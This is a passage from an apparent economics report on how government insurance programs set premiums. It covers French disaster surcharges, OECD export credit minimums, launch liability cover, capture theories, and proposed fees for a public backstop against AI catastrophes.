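The Cour des comptes rejects premium discounts for owners who protect their homes. It argues that the surcharge is so small that a discount could save an owner at most a few tens of euros a year, while the work costs hundreds or thousands. This argument is partly circular, since the surcharge on a dangerous house is small only because the rate is flat. If the villa's owner paid the full €700 and flood barriers halved the expected loss, the barriers would save €350 a year. The audit office also reports that many households don't have the cash for the work,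 which is a stronger objection because a higher premium would leave them with even less.

### Does solidarity extend to companies?

The French scheme insures businesses as well as households, and businesses paid about €0.9 billion of the €2.2 billion in surcharges that insurers collected in 2024. A flooded bakery is as much a victim of the weather as the family upstairs, so it has a similar claim to solidarity.

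A bank or a reactor operator is in a different position, because the public programs that cover it exist mainly to protect other people from its failures. It also controls much of its own risk, by deciding which loans to make or how much to spend on maintenance. Some of its risk is still bad luck, such as the fall in farm prices that Kansas banks faced in the 1920s. But shareholders can limit their exposure to bad luck by spreading their money across many companies, while most homeowners have much of their wealth in one house.

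France's own social security system shows that solidarity with accident victims is compatible with charging more to the companies that cause accidents. Injured workers receive benefits under the same rules whoever employs them, but employers with at least 150 staff pay contributions based on their own accident records. The smallest employers pay an average rate for their industry, since one accident at a firm with five workers is weak evidence of how careful the firm is. HCSP models its most ambitious proposal, replacing disaster premiums with "climate contributions," on social security, but social security already charges large employers by risk for workplace accidents.

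The best reply is that companies pass their costs on to customers and workers rather than bearing them. A high premium for a dangerous firm may mean higher prices for poor customers, or lost jobs in a town with one large employer. Like families exposed to bad weather, these people did not choose the risk.

But companies pass on flat premiums too. If firms A and B, with expected losses of $1 million and $4 million, each have 100,000 customers and pass on their whole premiums, risk-based premiums would cost A's customers $10 each and B's customers $40. A flat premium would cost every customer $25, so A's customers would each pay $15 toward the risks of a company they don't buy from. Solidarity is no reason to favor B's customers over A's, unless B's customers are poorer.

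In a competitive market, firms can also pass on a premium increase more easily when it is the same for all of them, because they can all raise their prices together. If only B's premium rises, customers can switch to A, so B's owners have to absorb some of the cost or make the firm safer.

The reply is stronger where customers can't switch, as with a local electricity monopoly, or where workers can't find other jobs. Even then, a low premium is a poor way to help them, because the company decides how much of the saving to pass on unless a regulator sets its prices. A government could instead charge the company a premium that reflects its risk and use some of the money to lower customers' bills or retrain workers.

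## Export credit insurance and industrial policy

Governments sometimes deliberately underprice insurance to help an industry grow, as Congress did with early nuclear power. They also underpriced it for exporters for decades, then agreed with one another to charge according to risk.

A foreign company that buys a power plant or a fleet of trains usually wants years to pay. A bank lends it the money, and an export credit agency in the seller's country promises to repay the bank if the buyer defaults. The agency, which is a government body or a company acting for the government, charges a premium for taking the risk. Some agencies also insure the exporter or lend to the buyer directly. According to GAO's *U.S. Export-Import Bank* (2012), longer-term support of this kind financed only about 0.6% of the exports of the Group of Seven (G7) countries in 2008. But it matters a lot in some industries,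 and in 2009 it provided about 40% of the world's aircraft financing.

### Why each government undercuts

Suppose a foreign utility buys $100 million of turbines, pays $15 million down and borrows the other $85 million. If the expected loss on the loan is 6%, the fair premium is $5.1 million. If the exporter's government charges only 2%, or $1.7 million, the utility saves $3.4 million. For the utility, this is equivalent to a 3.4% price cut, but taxpayers bear the cost instead of the exporter.

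Suppose manufacturers in two countries offer equally good turbines at the same price, and the contract is worth $8 million to whichever country wins it. If their governments charge the same premium, each country has an even chance of winning.

| | Country B charges the fair premium | Country B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A charges the fair premium** | A expects $4 million, B expects $4 million | A gets nothing, B gets $4.6 million |
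| **Country A undercuts** | A gets $4.6 million, B gets nothing | A expects $2.3 million, B expects $2.3 million |

Each country does better by undercutting, whatever the other does. But when both undercut, each still wins half the time and now pays $3.4 million whenever it wins. Together they lose $3.4 million, all of which goes to the foreign utility.

Both countries would gain from an agreed minimum premium, but the minimum has to rise with risk. If it were a flat 4%, governments could still undercut each other on a buyer whose fair premium was 10%. A buyer whose fair premium was 1% would have to pay four times that, and would probably borrow without the agency's help.

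### The minimum premiums of 1999

Twenty countries agreed in 1978 to limit how generous their export loans could be. Their agreement, the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits, operates within the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. It is not legally binding in itself, but the European Union has written it into its own law.

The early rules covered terms such as interest rates and repayment periods but not premiums, so a government that could no longer offer cheap loans could still offer cheap insurance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending the Decision of 4 April 1978* (1998) acknowledged that premiums could play a major role in distorting competition.

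In 1994 the participants declared that premiums should reflect risk and cover long-term operating costs and losses. Experts worked on the technical questions for about three years, and governments reached a deal in June 1997. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) said in a press release that it had "pushed hard" for the deal (Ex-Im Bank 1997). Congress had told the bank to negotiate reductions in the cost of government-supported export finance. The Commission wanted to end distortions of competition, which also existed among its own member states.

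World Trade Organization (WTO) rules gave governments another reason to agree, because they treat export credit insurance as a prohibited subsidy if its premiums are too low to cover long-term costs and losses. Exporters also had less reason to resist than most people who lose a subsidy, because their foreign competitors were losing theirs too.

The minimum premiums took effect in April 1999, though South Korea had three more years to phase them in. The rules divided buyers' countries into seven risk categories. Ex-Im Bank's *Risk Premia* shows that by 2003 most G7 agencies charged the minimum or slightly more on loans to governments. That suggests the minimum was holding prices up, although some agencies may have found it convenient to use the agreed figure.

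### Private buyers and the rules of 2011

The 1999 rules set a minimum premium only for the risk of lending to a country's government. An agency could charge a private company in that country the same minimum, however weak the company's finances were.

In 2003 the average surcharge for non-government buyers in Mexico ranged from 5% of the minimum premium at Ex-Im Bank to 121% at another G7 agency. In Turkey it ranged from 1%, again at Ex-Im Bank, to 119%. If the minimum was 4%, Ex-Im Bank would have charged about 4.2% in Mexico and the most expensive agency about 8.8%. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the buyers, because Ex-Im Bank assessed each one individually while many European agencies charged by type of buyer. Ex-Im Bank had campaigned for minimum premiums, but it charged the least in both countries when the rules let it choose its own surcharge.

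Governments agreed in 2010 to close this gap, and the new rules took effect in September 2011. The rules set minimum premiums for private buyers based on their creditworthiness and, according to EXIM, slightly lowered the minimums for government buyers. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) gives two aims for the rules: fairer competition among exporters and protection for the agencies against WTO challenges to their whole programs.

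A further agreement in 2016 covered buyers in rich countries, where private lenders usually compete. For these buyers, agencies have to base their premiums on market prices, such as the yield on a buyer's bonds, so that they don't undercut private lenders.

### Calculating a premium

The OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) contains the current formula for countries in categories 1 to 7. For a standard insurance policy that covers 95% of the loan, it simplifies to

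*premium = [(a × H + b) + (c × H × (1 − E))] × (1 − T)*

- *H* is the length of the risk in years, which is half the period over which the bank pays out the loan plus the whole repayment period.
- *a* and *b* depend on the country's risk category.
- *c* depends on the buyer's risk category within that country, and is zero for the government itself.
- *E* is a discount for security, such as a claim on the buyer's equipment, and can't exceed 0.35.
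- *T* is a discount for long loans to buyers with ratings below investment grade. It is 0.018 for each year of *H* beyond ten, up to 0.15.

Suppose the utility is a private company rated B+ in a category 4 country. The bank pays out the loan over two years and the utility repays it over the next ten, so *H* is 11. For this country and buyer, *a* is 0.55, *b* is 0.35 and *c* is 0.35. The country's risk adds 6.40% and the buyer's adds 3.85%, for a total of 10.25%. The discount for a long loan reduces this to 10.07%, or $8.56 million on a loan of $85 million. The utility can pay this premium up front or borrow the money for it.

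| Change to the example | Minimum premium | On $85 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.07% | $8.56 million |
| The buyer is the country's government | 6.40% | $5.44 million |
| The buyer has a rating of B− or worse | 15.03% | $12.78 million |
| The buyer provides the most security that counts | 8.74% | $7.43 million |
| The buyer repays in five years, not ten | 5.75% | $4.89 million |
| The policy covers 100% of the loan | 10.77% | $9.15 million |
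| Category 1 country, buyer with a rating of AA− or better | 2.55% | $2.17 million |
| Category 7 country, buyer with a rating of B− or worse | 16.58% | $14.09 million |

Full cover costs more because the agency insures more of the loan and adds a small surcharge, which offsets the commercial advantage of offering better cover. Agencies can discount the country part of the premium by up to 20% when the loan is in the buyer's own currency.

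Participants added the discount for long loans in 2023, when they also extended the standard repayment limit to 15 years. The discount may correct an overcharge, though it appears to move away from risk-based pricing. The formula adds the same amount for every extra year, but a weak company that has survived for ten years is usually less likely to default than it was at the start.

The OECD sorts countries into risk categories with a model based on their payment records, finances and economies, then adjusts the results for political risk. It reviews the categories at least once a year, and agencies must apply a country's new rates within five working days. It publishes the categories, so anyone can see which countries the participants consider riskiest. A bad rating is less likely to start a run on a country than on a bank, partly because investors already follow countries' debts closely.

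### What the rules leave out

Several rules let an agency charge less than the usual minimum. If two agencies put the same buyer in different risk categories, they are supposed to agree on one. If they can't, the stricter agency may use the other's more favorable category, so the more optimistic agency can set the price for both. An agency may also match a cheaper offer from a competitor, including one from a country that never joined the Arrangement.

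China is by far the most important of those countries. EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* estimates that China's two agencies provided about $23.5 billion of medium- and long-term export credit in 2025, second to Italy's $26.4 billion. Neither agency answered EXIM's request for data, and one puts confidentiality clauses in its loans to governments. This secrecy makes it hard to tell how often China undercuts the minimum premium, or to check a buyer's claim that a Chinese bank has offered better terms.

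The Arrangement also excludes military equipment, farm commodities and loans of less than two years. It doesn't apply to support for a company's foreign investments or to "untied" loans, which don't require the borrower to buy from the lender's country. An agency can use an untied loan to win goodwill, and perhaps future orders, without following the premium rules.

| Official support worldwide | 2016 | 2025 |
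|---|---|---|
| Export credits under the Arrangement | $66.9 billion | $98.5 billion |
| Other export credits, now mostly Chinese | $49.0 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Foreign investment, untied and market-rate support | $112.0 billion | $74.5 billion |

GAO warned in 2012 that China and other outsiders threatened the Arrangement, but the Arrangement's share of these export credits rose from 58% in 2016 to 80% in 2025. These figures probably understate China's role, because its state-owned companies and banks now finance many foreign projects without help from the two agencies.

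The United States has responded by matching Chinese offers. In 2019 Congress told EXIM to create a program to compete with China in ten fields, including AI and semiconductors, and the program authorized $2.97 billion in 2025. The Arrangement allows matching, which may be necessary to win a particular contract, but matching brings back the subsidy that the minimum premiums were meant to prevent.

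European governments are under similar pressure. *European export finance needs a reboot* (McCaffrey and Poitiers, 2025) describes how agencies that once had purely commercial aims now pursue strategic ones, such as securing raw materials. *Council Conclusions on export credits* (Council of the EU, 2026) called for changes to help European exporters compete with countries outside the Arrangement, and G7 export credit agencies (2026) agreed in April to work together on a second round of reforms. Lower premiums for favored industries would weaken risk-based pricing, but more flexible repayment terms need not, as long as the premium rises with the added risk.

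### Free cover for rocket launches

The US government gives commercial space launches catastrophe cover without charging a premium. Under a 1988 law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss" that each licensed launch could cause to the public. The launch company must insure itself for that amount, up to $500 million. The law provided for the government to pay claims above the insurance, up to another $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation, if Congress approved the money.

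The motive was industrial policy, since American launch companies were competing with Europe's Ariane rockets. France capped the liability of Ariane's operator at about €60 million and covered the rest. Launching countries have never agreed on a minimum premium for this cover, so a government that started charging for it would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

The insurance requirement still varies with risk. Suppose the FAA estimates a maximum probable loss of $20 million for a small rocket that flies over open ocean and $200 million for a large one that passes near towns. The company launching the large rocket has to buy ten times as much insurance, at a price set by a private insurer. By contrast, the operator of every large nuclear site has to carry the same amount, wherever the site is.

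The FAA sets each estimate so that the chance of larger losses to the public is below one in ten million. If those larger losses exceeded the insurance by $500 million on average, the free federal cover would be worth less than $50 a launch, which would hardly justify collecting a premium.

But that value depends on the FAA's estimates. If the true chance were a thousand times higher, the cover would be worth up to $50,000 a launch. In 2012 GAO urged the FAA to update its method, which still used a 1988 figure of $3 million per casualty. Like the liability limit for nuclear plants, the $500 million limit favors the most dangerous operators, since a company whose maximum probable loss is $800 million has to insure only $500 million.

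### China's plan to widen AI insurance

On March 2, 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with priority fields including AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes plans for a national system of risk reserves to support specialized insurance, with pilots in three regions that include Beijing, Shanghai and the cities around Hong Kong. The state-controlled insurer PICC already insures against claims that AI-generated content infringed a copyright, misused someone's image or damaged a reputation.

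The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argues that China is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI while the United States is letting insurers slow it down. US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The specialized policies that remain cover at most about $50 million per customer. CSIS recommends that the US collect data on AI incidents, coordinate federal and state policy, license independent organizations to check companies' safety claims, and prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. It does not want the US to copy China's state-controlled insurers.

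The contrast may be smaller than it appears. The guidelines are new, and PICC's policies cover fairly ordinary legal claims rather than catastrophes. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry, but this growth doesn't show whether the insurance was cheap or whether riskier companies paid more for it. CSIS also notes that Chinese insurers face less litigation, so a Chinese company may have less liability to insure. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries that AI is uninsurable were exaggerated, since existing policies were already paying some claims.

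If the US does respond, subsidizing premiums would be the riskiest way to do it. China could increase its own support in return, as governments did with export credits, and there is no agreed minimum premium to stop either country. Better data and independent checks would not start a subsidy race, because they help insurers offer cover while charging dangerous companies more. Export credit agencies already combine wide cover with risk-based premiums. They can insure a loan to a weak company in a category 7 country, but the minimum premium is more than six times what the safest buyers in a category 1 country would pay.

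## What explains flat pricing across the eight programs

Export credit agencies once sold cheap cover but later began charging more for higher risks, the opposite of the drift that critics of government insurance describe. The table compares them with the other seven programs.

| Program | First pricing rule | Present rule | Direction | Number of payers | Who gained from flat or low prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
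| US bank deposits | One rate (1933) | Rates that rise with risk | Toward risk | About 4,300 banks | Weak banks |
| US floods | Discounts for older buildings (1968) | A price for each property, with capped increases | Toward risk, with a reversal in 2014 | 4.5 million policyholders, plus taxpayers | Owners of older and remapped homes |
| Florida's Citizens | Rates that varied by place (2002) | The same, with increases capped at 15% | Away from risk, then partly back | Millions of home and car policyholders | Coastal owners |
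| US nuclear accidents | Equal charge after an accident (1975) | The same | None | Owners of 95 reactors | Owners of riskier reactors |
| US terrorism | Nothing in advance, a surcharge after an attack (2002) | The same | None | Businesses nationwide | City-center owners and their lenders |
| US vaccine injuries | Four rates (1987) | 75 cents per disease | Toward flat | A handful of manufacturers | Makers of DPT and MMR |
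| French disasters | One percentage (1982) | The same, at a higher rate | None | Tens of millions of households and firms | Owners in exposed places |
| Export credits | Each government's own price | A minimum that rises with risk | Toward risk | Foreign buyers, deal by deal | Exporters and their customers |

Three programs moved toward risk-based pricing, and only the vaccine tax moved clearly toward a flat rate. Florida's program moved in both directions. The nuclear, terrorism and French programs have each kept the same basic pricing rule throughout.

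This fits poorly with the argument in Leonard and Zeckhauser's *Public Insurance Provision and Non-Market Failures* (1983) that virtually all public insurance changes in the same way. They argued that benefits become entitlements, the program's employees defend it, and redistribution grows. In a private market, they wrote, brick buildings end up with cheaper fire insurance than wooden ones, but in public insurance "there is no mechanism to attune rates to levels of risk."

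Their claim about prices has not held up well, since all three moves toward risk-based pricing came after 1983. Many of their examples, such as Social Security, farm price supports and public medical care, are a poor guide to how governments set insurance premiums. They were closer to the truth in saying that flat pricing persists. It rarely corrects itself, and France's has lasted more than forty years.

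### Small groups with a lot at stake

The usual explanation for flat prices starts with the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that people with a shared interest won't necessarily act on it. Suppose a change in the terrorism surcharge would save 10,000 small-town shops $100 each and cost ten owners of city towers $100,000 each. A lobbying campaign costs $200,000. The shops could fund one with $20 apiece, but each shop does better by keeping its $20 and letting the others pay. The tower owners would need $20,000 each, but with only ten of them, everyone would notice who hadn't contributed.

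Olson therefore expected large, unorganized groups to pay and small groups to collect. He pointed to the small size of most trade associations. Of 421 in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

Terrorism reinsurance fits his argument well, since its beneficiaries lobbied Congress in 2026 and none of the letters on record were written on behalf of businesses in low-risk towns. The nuclear program fits badly, because Congress moved most of the burden from taxpayers to a few dozen utilities after 1975, even though taxpayers are about as large and unorganized as a group can be.

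Olson's theory can account for the flood program, even though homeowners number in the millions and still got Congress to retreat in 2014. He argued that large groups can lobby when an organization already exists for some other reason. American farmers failed for decades to build a lasting lobby. Then governments began paying for county agents to advise them, and many states required farmers to form an association before they could get an agent. Those associations grew into the Farm Bureau. The flooded homeowners likewise had allies in realtors and home builders, whose trade associations already had staff and members.

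But Olson's theory explains low prices better than flat ones. Vincent Smith, an agricultural economist, concluded that coalitions of farm groups and insurers shaped major changes to federal crop insurance in 1989, 1994 and 2000, at growing cost to taxpayers. Those coalitions won farmers a large discount, but farmers with riskier crops still pay more.

*Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) suggests why an industry might fight over the size of its bill and ignore how the bill varies. Richard Posner, a legal scholar, compared an industry seeking favorable rules to a cartel. The more alike its members' interests are, the more easily they can agree on what to ask for. Every bank wants lower premiums, but a proposal to charge weak banks more divides the membership. The vaccine manufacturers' lobbying after 1997 fits this pattern, since they asked for a smaller tax and did not seek to change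 its structure. Small and large American banks do argue over who should pay more, but they do so through separate trade associations.

### Small firms, whether or not they are safe

The economist George Stigler went further than Olson in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Politicians need votes and money, which an industry can supply, while a voter who loses a few dollars won't spend the time to find out why.

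Stigler also argued that established firms would rather have rules that keep competitors out than cash from the government, because new firms would enter and claim a share of the cash. In one of his examples, deposit insurance, he reported that the FDIC had cut entry into commercial banking by 60% by using its power to decide which new banks to insure.

The program's later history contradicts him. From 1996 to 2006, hundreds of new banks got free cover from a fund that older banks had filled. An industry that controlled its regulator would probably not have chosen that, although the older banks were also paying nothing.

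Stigler also argued that politicians give small firms more weight than a market would, an idea that fits the eight programs better. When the government rationed cheap imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Deposit insurance followed this pattern in 1935, when the charge on total deposits fell most heavily on large banks. Nuclear insurance exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the shared premium.

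These rules favor firms for being small, whether they are safe or risky. A flat rate can therefore result from a dispute over firm size in which no one considered risk.

Stigler's critics think he claimed too much, and a retrospective in ProMarket puts this first among his article's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which now usually means an industry's success in turning a regulator or law to its own benefit.

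His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman has since offered a less absolute version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a rule may do good overall and still favor established firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, for example, aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying with it drove out many smaller ones. The same law shifted deposit insurance premiums toward large banks, so a study of the premiums alone would count small banks as winners.

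### Spreading the bill

Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) comes closest to predicting compressed premiums. He assumed that a regulator wants political support from several groups at once. Such a regulator avoids giving everything to one group, because the last dollar taken from an angry payer loses more support than it wins elsewhere. The regulator therefore spreads gains and losses across the groups, and prices differ less than costs do.

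Suppose firms A and B have expected losses of $1 million and $4 million, and, for illustration, that each firm's opposition equals the square of its bill in millions of dollars. If each pays a fair premium, equal to its expected losses, total opposition is 1 + 16 = 17. If both pay $2.5 million, total opposition is 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5, the lowest possible with premiums that raise the same $5 million.

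This assumes that A looks only at the size of its bill. If A learns its expected loss, it will also resent being charged more than that. If this adds the square of the overcharge to A's opposition, total opposition is lowest when A pays $2 million and B pays $3 million. If A resents the overcharge four times as much, the regulator minimizes opposition by charging A $1.5 million and B $3.5 million. Premiums therefore move closer to expected losses as low-risk payers learn that they are being overcharged.

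The bank premiums of 1993, which rose far less than failure rates did, illustrate this compression well. But Peltzman's theory would not have predicted the vaccine tax of 1987, whose widely differing rates lasted almost ten years. It also doesn't easily explain why every large nuclear reactor pays an identical charge. A regulator balancing several groups should usually set prices somewhere between fair and flat, so the identical charge probably needs another explanation, such as simplicity.

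### A tax inside the price

In *Taxation by Regulation*, Posner (1971) asked why regulated companies often keep providing services that lose money, sometimes indefinitely, and pay for them with profits from other services. Companies in a competitive market couldn't afford to do this, and a regulator who served only the companies wouldn't make them do it. Posner concluded that governments also use regulation to tax some customers and help others.

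On this view, low-risk customers pay extra because a legislature wants to help somebody without raising taxes. Chakravorti and Spiegel, who build on Posner's theory, list a sense of equity, a wish for universal service and the political strength of the group that benefits as reasons for such subsidies. They also use the theory to explain why governments protect regulated companies from new competitors. A competitor would go after the overcharged customers first, and the money for the subsidy would disappear.

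France fits this theory closely. Its surcharge on insurance bills pays for a public purpose, and no insurer can win customers in low-risk areas by offering a lower percentage. American flood insurance doesn't fit, because taxpayers paid for most of the subsidy and the government had no way to keep its overcharged customers once private insurers started competing for them.

Economists generally dislike hidden taxes of this kind. They would rather let insurers charge the fair price and have the government send money to the people it wants to help. Brooks, Galle and Maher (2018), in *Cross-Subsidies*, defend hidden taxes in some cases, because people object less to a charge when it buys something they want, and a tax they don't notice changes their behavior less.

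Their main example is health insurance, where people can't do much about many of the traits that make them expensive to cover. The argument is weaker for banks and reactor operators, since one purpose of a premium is to change how they behave. It is weaker still for the terrorism surcharge, which would fall even on businesses that had declined terrorism cover.

### Telling capture from its rivals

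Posner admitted in 1974 that the economic theory of regulation was still "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it." When an industry gets what it wants, the theory's supporters can credit its organization if it is small and its votes if it is large.

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, similarly complain that studies often infer capture just from finding that a rule matches what an industry wanted. Officials may have agreed with the industry for good reasons, or the public may have wanted the same thing. To separate capture from these other explanations, researchers need evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

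The evidence from these programs suggests that industry capture doesn't explain flat pricing. If it did, there should be some record of an industry asking for a flat price. Merck asked for vaccine rates that reflected risk, while federal health officials proposed the flat tax. American insurers suggested a terrorism pool that would have collected premiums in advance, but the White House preferred a plan without advance premiums. Nuclear companies chose differentiated premiums in the mutual they own. Industries did lobby for lower charges and limits on liability, so capture may explain how much they pay in total.

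**Does the flat price protect sympathetic people or powerful ones?** American and French legislators both gave owners of second homes less protection than owners of main homes. A theory based on organized interests predicts that owners of second homes would do well, because they tend to have money and a lot to lose. Their weaker protection may reflect a concern for fairness, but they also often vote elsewhere, which could give legislators less reason to protect them. A better test would compare owners who vote in the district with owners who don't, among people with similar homes and incomes.

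A flat price isn't always the fairest. *Premium Justice* considers two customers, one of whom has unlucky genes, and argues on egalitarian grounds that charging each according to risk can be more just. A politician's appeal to fairness therefore doesn't explain why a program charges a flat price. But French governments defend their cross-subsidy openly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they chose it because voters wouldn't notice.

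Officials who feared making weak firms fail would hold down the highest premiums but let prices vary among healthy firms. The FDIC did hold down its top rates for this reason, but in 2007 it also kept premiums for healthy banks close together, which that fear can't explain. A government can also help a struggling firm without charging everyone the same. In the nuclear program, for example, regulators can postpone a utility's payment.

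If prices are flat because governments lack information about risk, they should vary more as that information improves. Flood prices did, once Congress's limits on yearly increases allowed it. Vaccine prices have stayed flat despite thousands of decided claims. Insurers grade nuclear plants and France maps its clay soils, but neither government uses this information to set its charge.

A lack of data may be partly a result of flat pricing, because an agency that charges everyone the same has little reason to measure how risky each customer is. Governments agreed that export credit premiums should reflect risk before their experts had worked out how, and the FDIC built its best statistical models long after Congress ordered it to charge by risk.

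No single explanation covers all eight programs. When several of them began, ignorance was an obstacle to pricing by risk, and organized groups often kept the total bill low. After that, flat prices seem to have lasted mainly because few people had much reason to challenge them.

### What came before prices that follow risk

Leonard and Zeckhauser were right that governments lack the automatic pressure that makes private insurers charge less for brick buildings. The programs that moved toward risk-based pricing had some substitute for that pressure.

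| Move toward risk | What came before it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits, 1991 | Failures drained the fund, and examiners already graded banks | It lasted, apart from ten years when almost every bank paid nothing |
| Floods, 2012 | The program owed the Treasury billions of dollars after Hurricane Katrina | Congress undid much of it within two years |
| Export credits, 1999 | Competing governments agreed on minimum prices | It lasted, and governments extended it to private buyers' credit risk in 2011 |
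| Floods, 2021 | Models improved, and private insurers could undercut the program for low-risk owners | It remains in force despite a lawsuit by ten states |
| Florida's Citizens, from 2022 | Private insurers failed, and Citizens grew until a bad storm could have meant charges across the state | It remains in force, though Citizens has not faced a major test since it shrank |

**An empty fund** forces a government to raise money, but the government can do so by raising everyone's price equally, as France did in 2025 and the FDIC did in 2023. A fund that can borrow from the Treasury also faces less pressure to change. Charging every owner the full price would not have removed the flood program's need to borrow. Resources' *A Look at How the NFIP Differs from a Private Insurance Company* points out that ending the discounts would improve the program's finances but still leave it needing taxpayers'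 help after the worst years.

Low-risk payers who notice the subsidy have more effect on pricing when they can leave. A homeowner who gets a cheaper private quote can switch without understanding cross-subsidies or writing to Congress. Private insurers found many of the flood customers who were being overcharged. French households can't avoid the subsidy by switching, because the law sets the same percentage surcharge at every insurer.

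The nuclear and terrorism programs lack both kinds of pressure. They collect after a loss, so they have no fund that could run out beforehand, and safe parties have never received a bill to object to. This may be the main reason their rules haven't changed. After a large accident or attack, a few dozen utilities or thousands of businesses would see the cross-subsidy for the first time and would probably start arguing over who should pay.

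**Usable data** made it possible to charge by risk in every case that lasted, although data alone never seem to have been enough.

**An agreement with other governments** helped governments price by risk when each feared that charging more would hurt its own companies. Export credit is the clearest case. The European Union's deposit insurance rule works similarly. Members must consider a bank's risk when they set its charge, so no country can attract weak banks by ignoring their risk.

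Whether the new prices last depends partly on who sets them and how fast bills rise. In 2012 Congress itself voted for steep increases, so homeowners knew whom to blame. In 2021 FEMA changed the prices under existing law, and most bills rose slowly. Risk-based prices are easier to keep when an agency sets them and phases them in slowly, but a slow phase-in leaves some people paying less than the risk-based price for a decade or more.

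A full fund may hurt risk-based pricing as much as an empty fund helps it. Congress stopped charging most banks for deposit insurance in 1996 and flattened the vaccine tax in 1997, both times when the fund had plenty of money. These are only two cases, but they came a year apart, and in both Congress treated the charge mainly as a way to raise revenue.

### Eight chosen cases

Six of the eight programs are American, and Congress designed five of those, so they are not independent cases. They are also not a random sample, because people tend to study public insurance when they suspect a subsidy. This probably makes flat pricing look more common than it is. For example, since the 1930s American states have charged employers for unemployment insurance based partly on their layoff records, but that program isn't among the eight.

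There are nearly as many explanations as programs, and most programs fit more than one. Eight cases are enough to show that a theory fails somewhere, but too few to determine how much each cause contributed to flat pricing.

Even the direction of change depends on when one looks. An economist who studied the eight programs in 2000 would have had good reason to believe in a drift toward flat pricing. The vaccine tax had just become flat, most banks and thrifts were paying nothing for deposit insurance, and FEMA was still pricing flood insurance by broad zones. Only export credit had recently moved the other way.

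## Pricing a public backstop for AI catastrophes under deep uncertainty

A public backstop for AI losses would start as most of the eight programs did, with little data about the risk and good reasons to keep the price simple. Only the handful of companies that build the most capable AI models would pay for it.

Those companies can't buy nearly enough private insurance for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might cover catastrophic AI losses up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Trout also concluded that the market would probably fail much above $500 million, which is 0.5% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

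Several proposals would fill some of the gap, and they set a developer's price in different ways.

| Proposal | When developers pay | What sets each developer's price |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government indemnity | For each training run | Experts' estimates of the risk, and the computing power used |
| Layers like those for nuclear plants | Partly in advance, partly after a disaster | No rule yet for the government's layer |
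| A mutual owned by the developers | In advance | Whatever rules the members adopt |
| Shared residual liability | After another developer's disaster | Computing power, model size and AI revenue |
| Catastrophe bonds | Every year | A base rate plus a surcharge that depends on safety |

### A fee based on expert surveys

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes the most detailed pricing rule. Under this plan, the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't, and developers would have to pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. Trout measures size by "effective compute", the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. He wrote the paper as an independent researcher with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and he now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting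 Company, which sells AI insurance.

A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would be surveyed regularly for the probabilities. If the agency estimated the damage from a disaster at $100 billion and the experts gave a model a 0.2% chance of causing it, the fair fee would be $200 million.

The survey would include the developers themselves, who know the most about their models but save money if everyone underestimates the danger. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The experts then earn more if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. (A second payment rewards accurate predictions.)

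This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose experts can answer only "high risk" or "low risk". Those who believe the risk is high predict that 50% of experts will answer "high risk", while those who believe it is low predict that 20% will. The table shows what each kind of expert should expect if everyone else is honest.

| Private belief | Answer given | Expected share giving that answer | Expected average prediction | Result |
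|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High (honest) | 50% | 32% | Gain |
| High | Low (false) | 50% | 63% | Loss |
| Low | Low (honest) | 80% | 73% | Gain |
| Low | High (false) | 20% | 24% | Loss |

The method uses a geometric average, so the predictions for "high" and "low" don't add up to 100%. Each expert expects to do better by telling the truth.

A developer still has a reason to lie, because the fee could be far larger than the survey payment. Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers could then agree to give one another low estimates, but each would be tempted to break the deal and raise its competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure most respondents were independent experts. Having mostly independent respondents matters a lot, because a developer that can't lower its own fee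 may instead exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models.

The Bayesian truth serum also rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy. If no expert knows the chance of a catastrophe, the survey will produce an average of honest guesses.

Trout criticizes the indemnity fees once charged to nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take more care. His own fee could have a similar flaw. His sample survey question asks how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If that were the only question, two developers using the same computing power would pay the same fee, even if one were more careful. He also mentions individualized fees, but these would reward care only if experts judged the developers by name.

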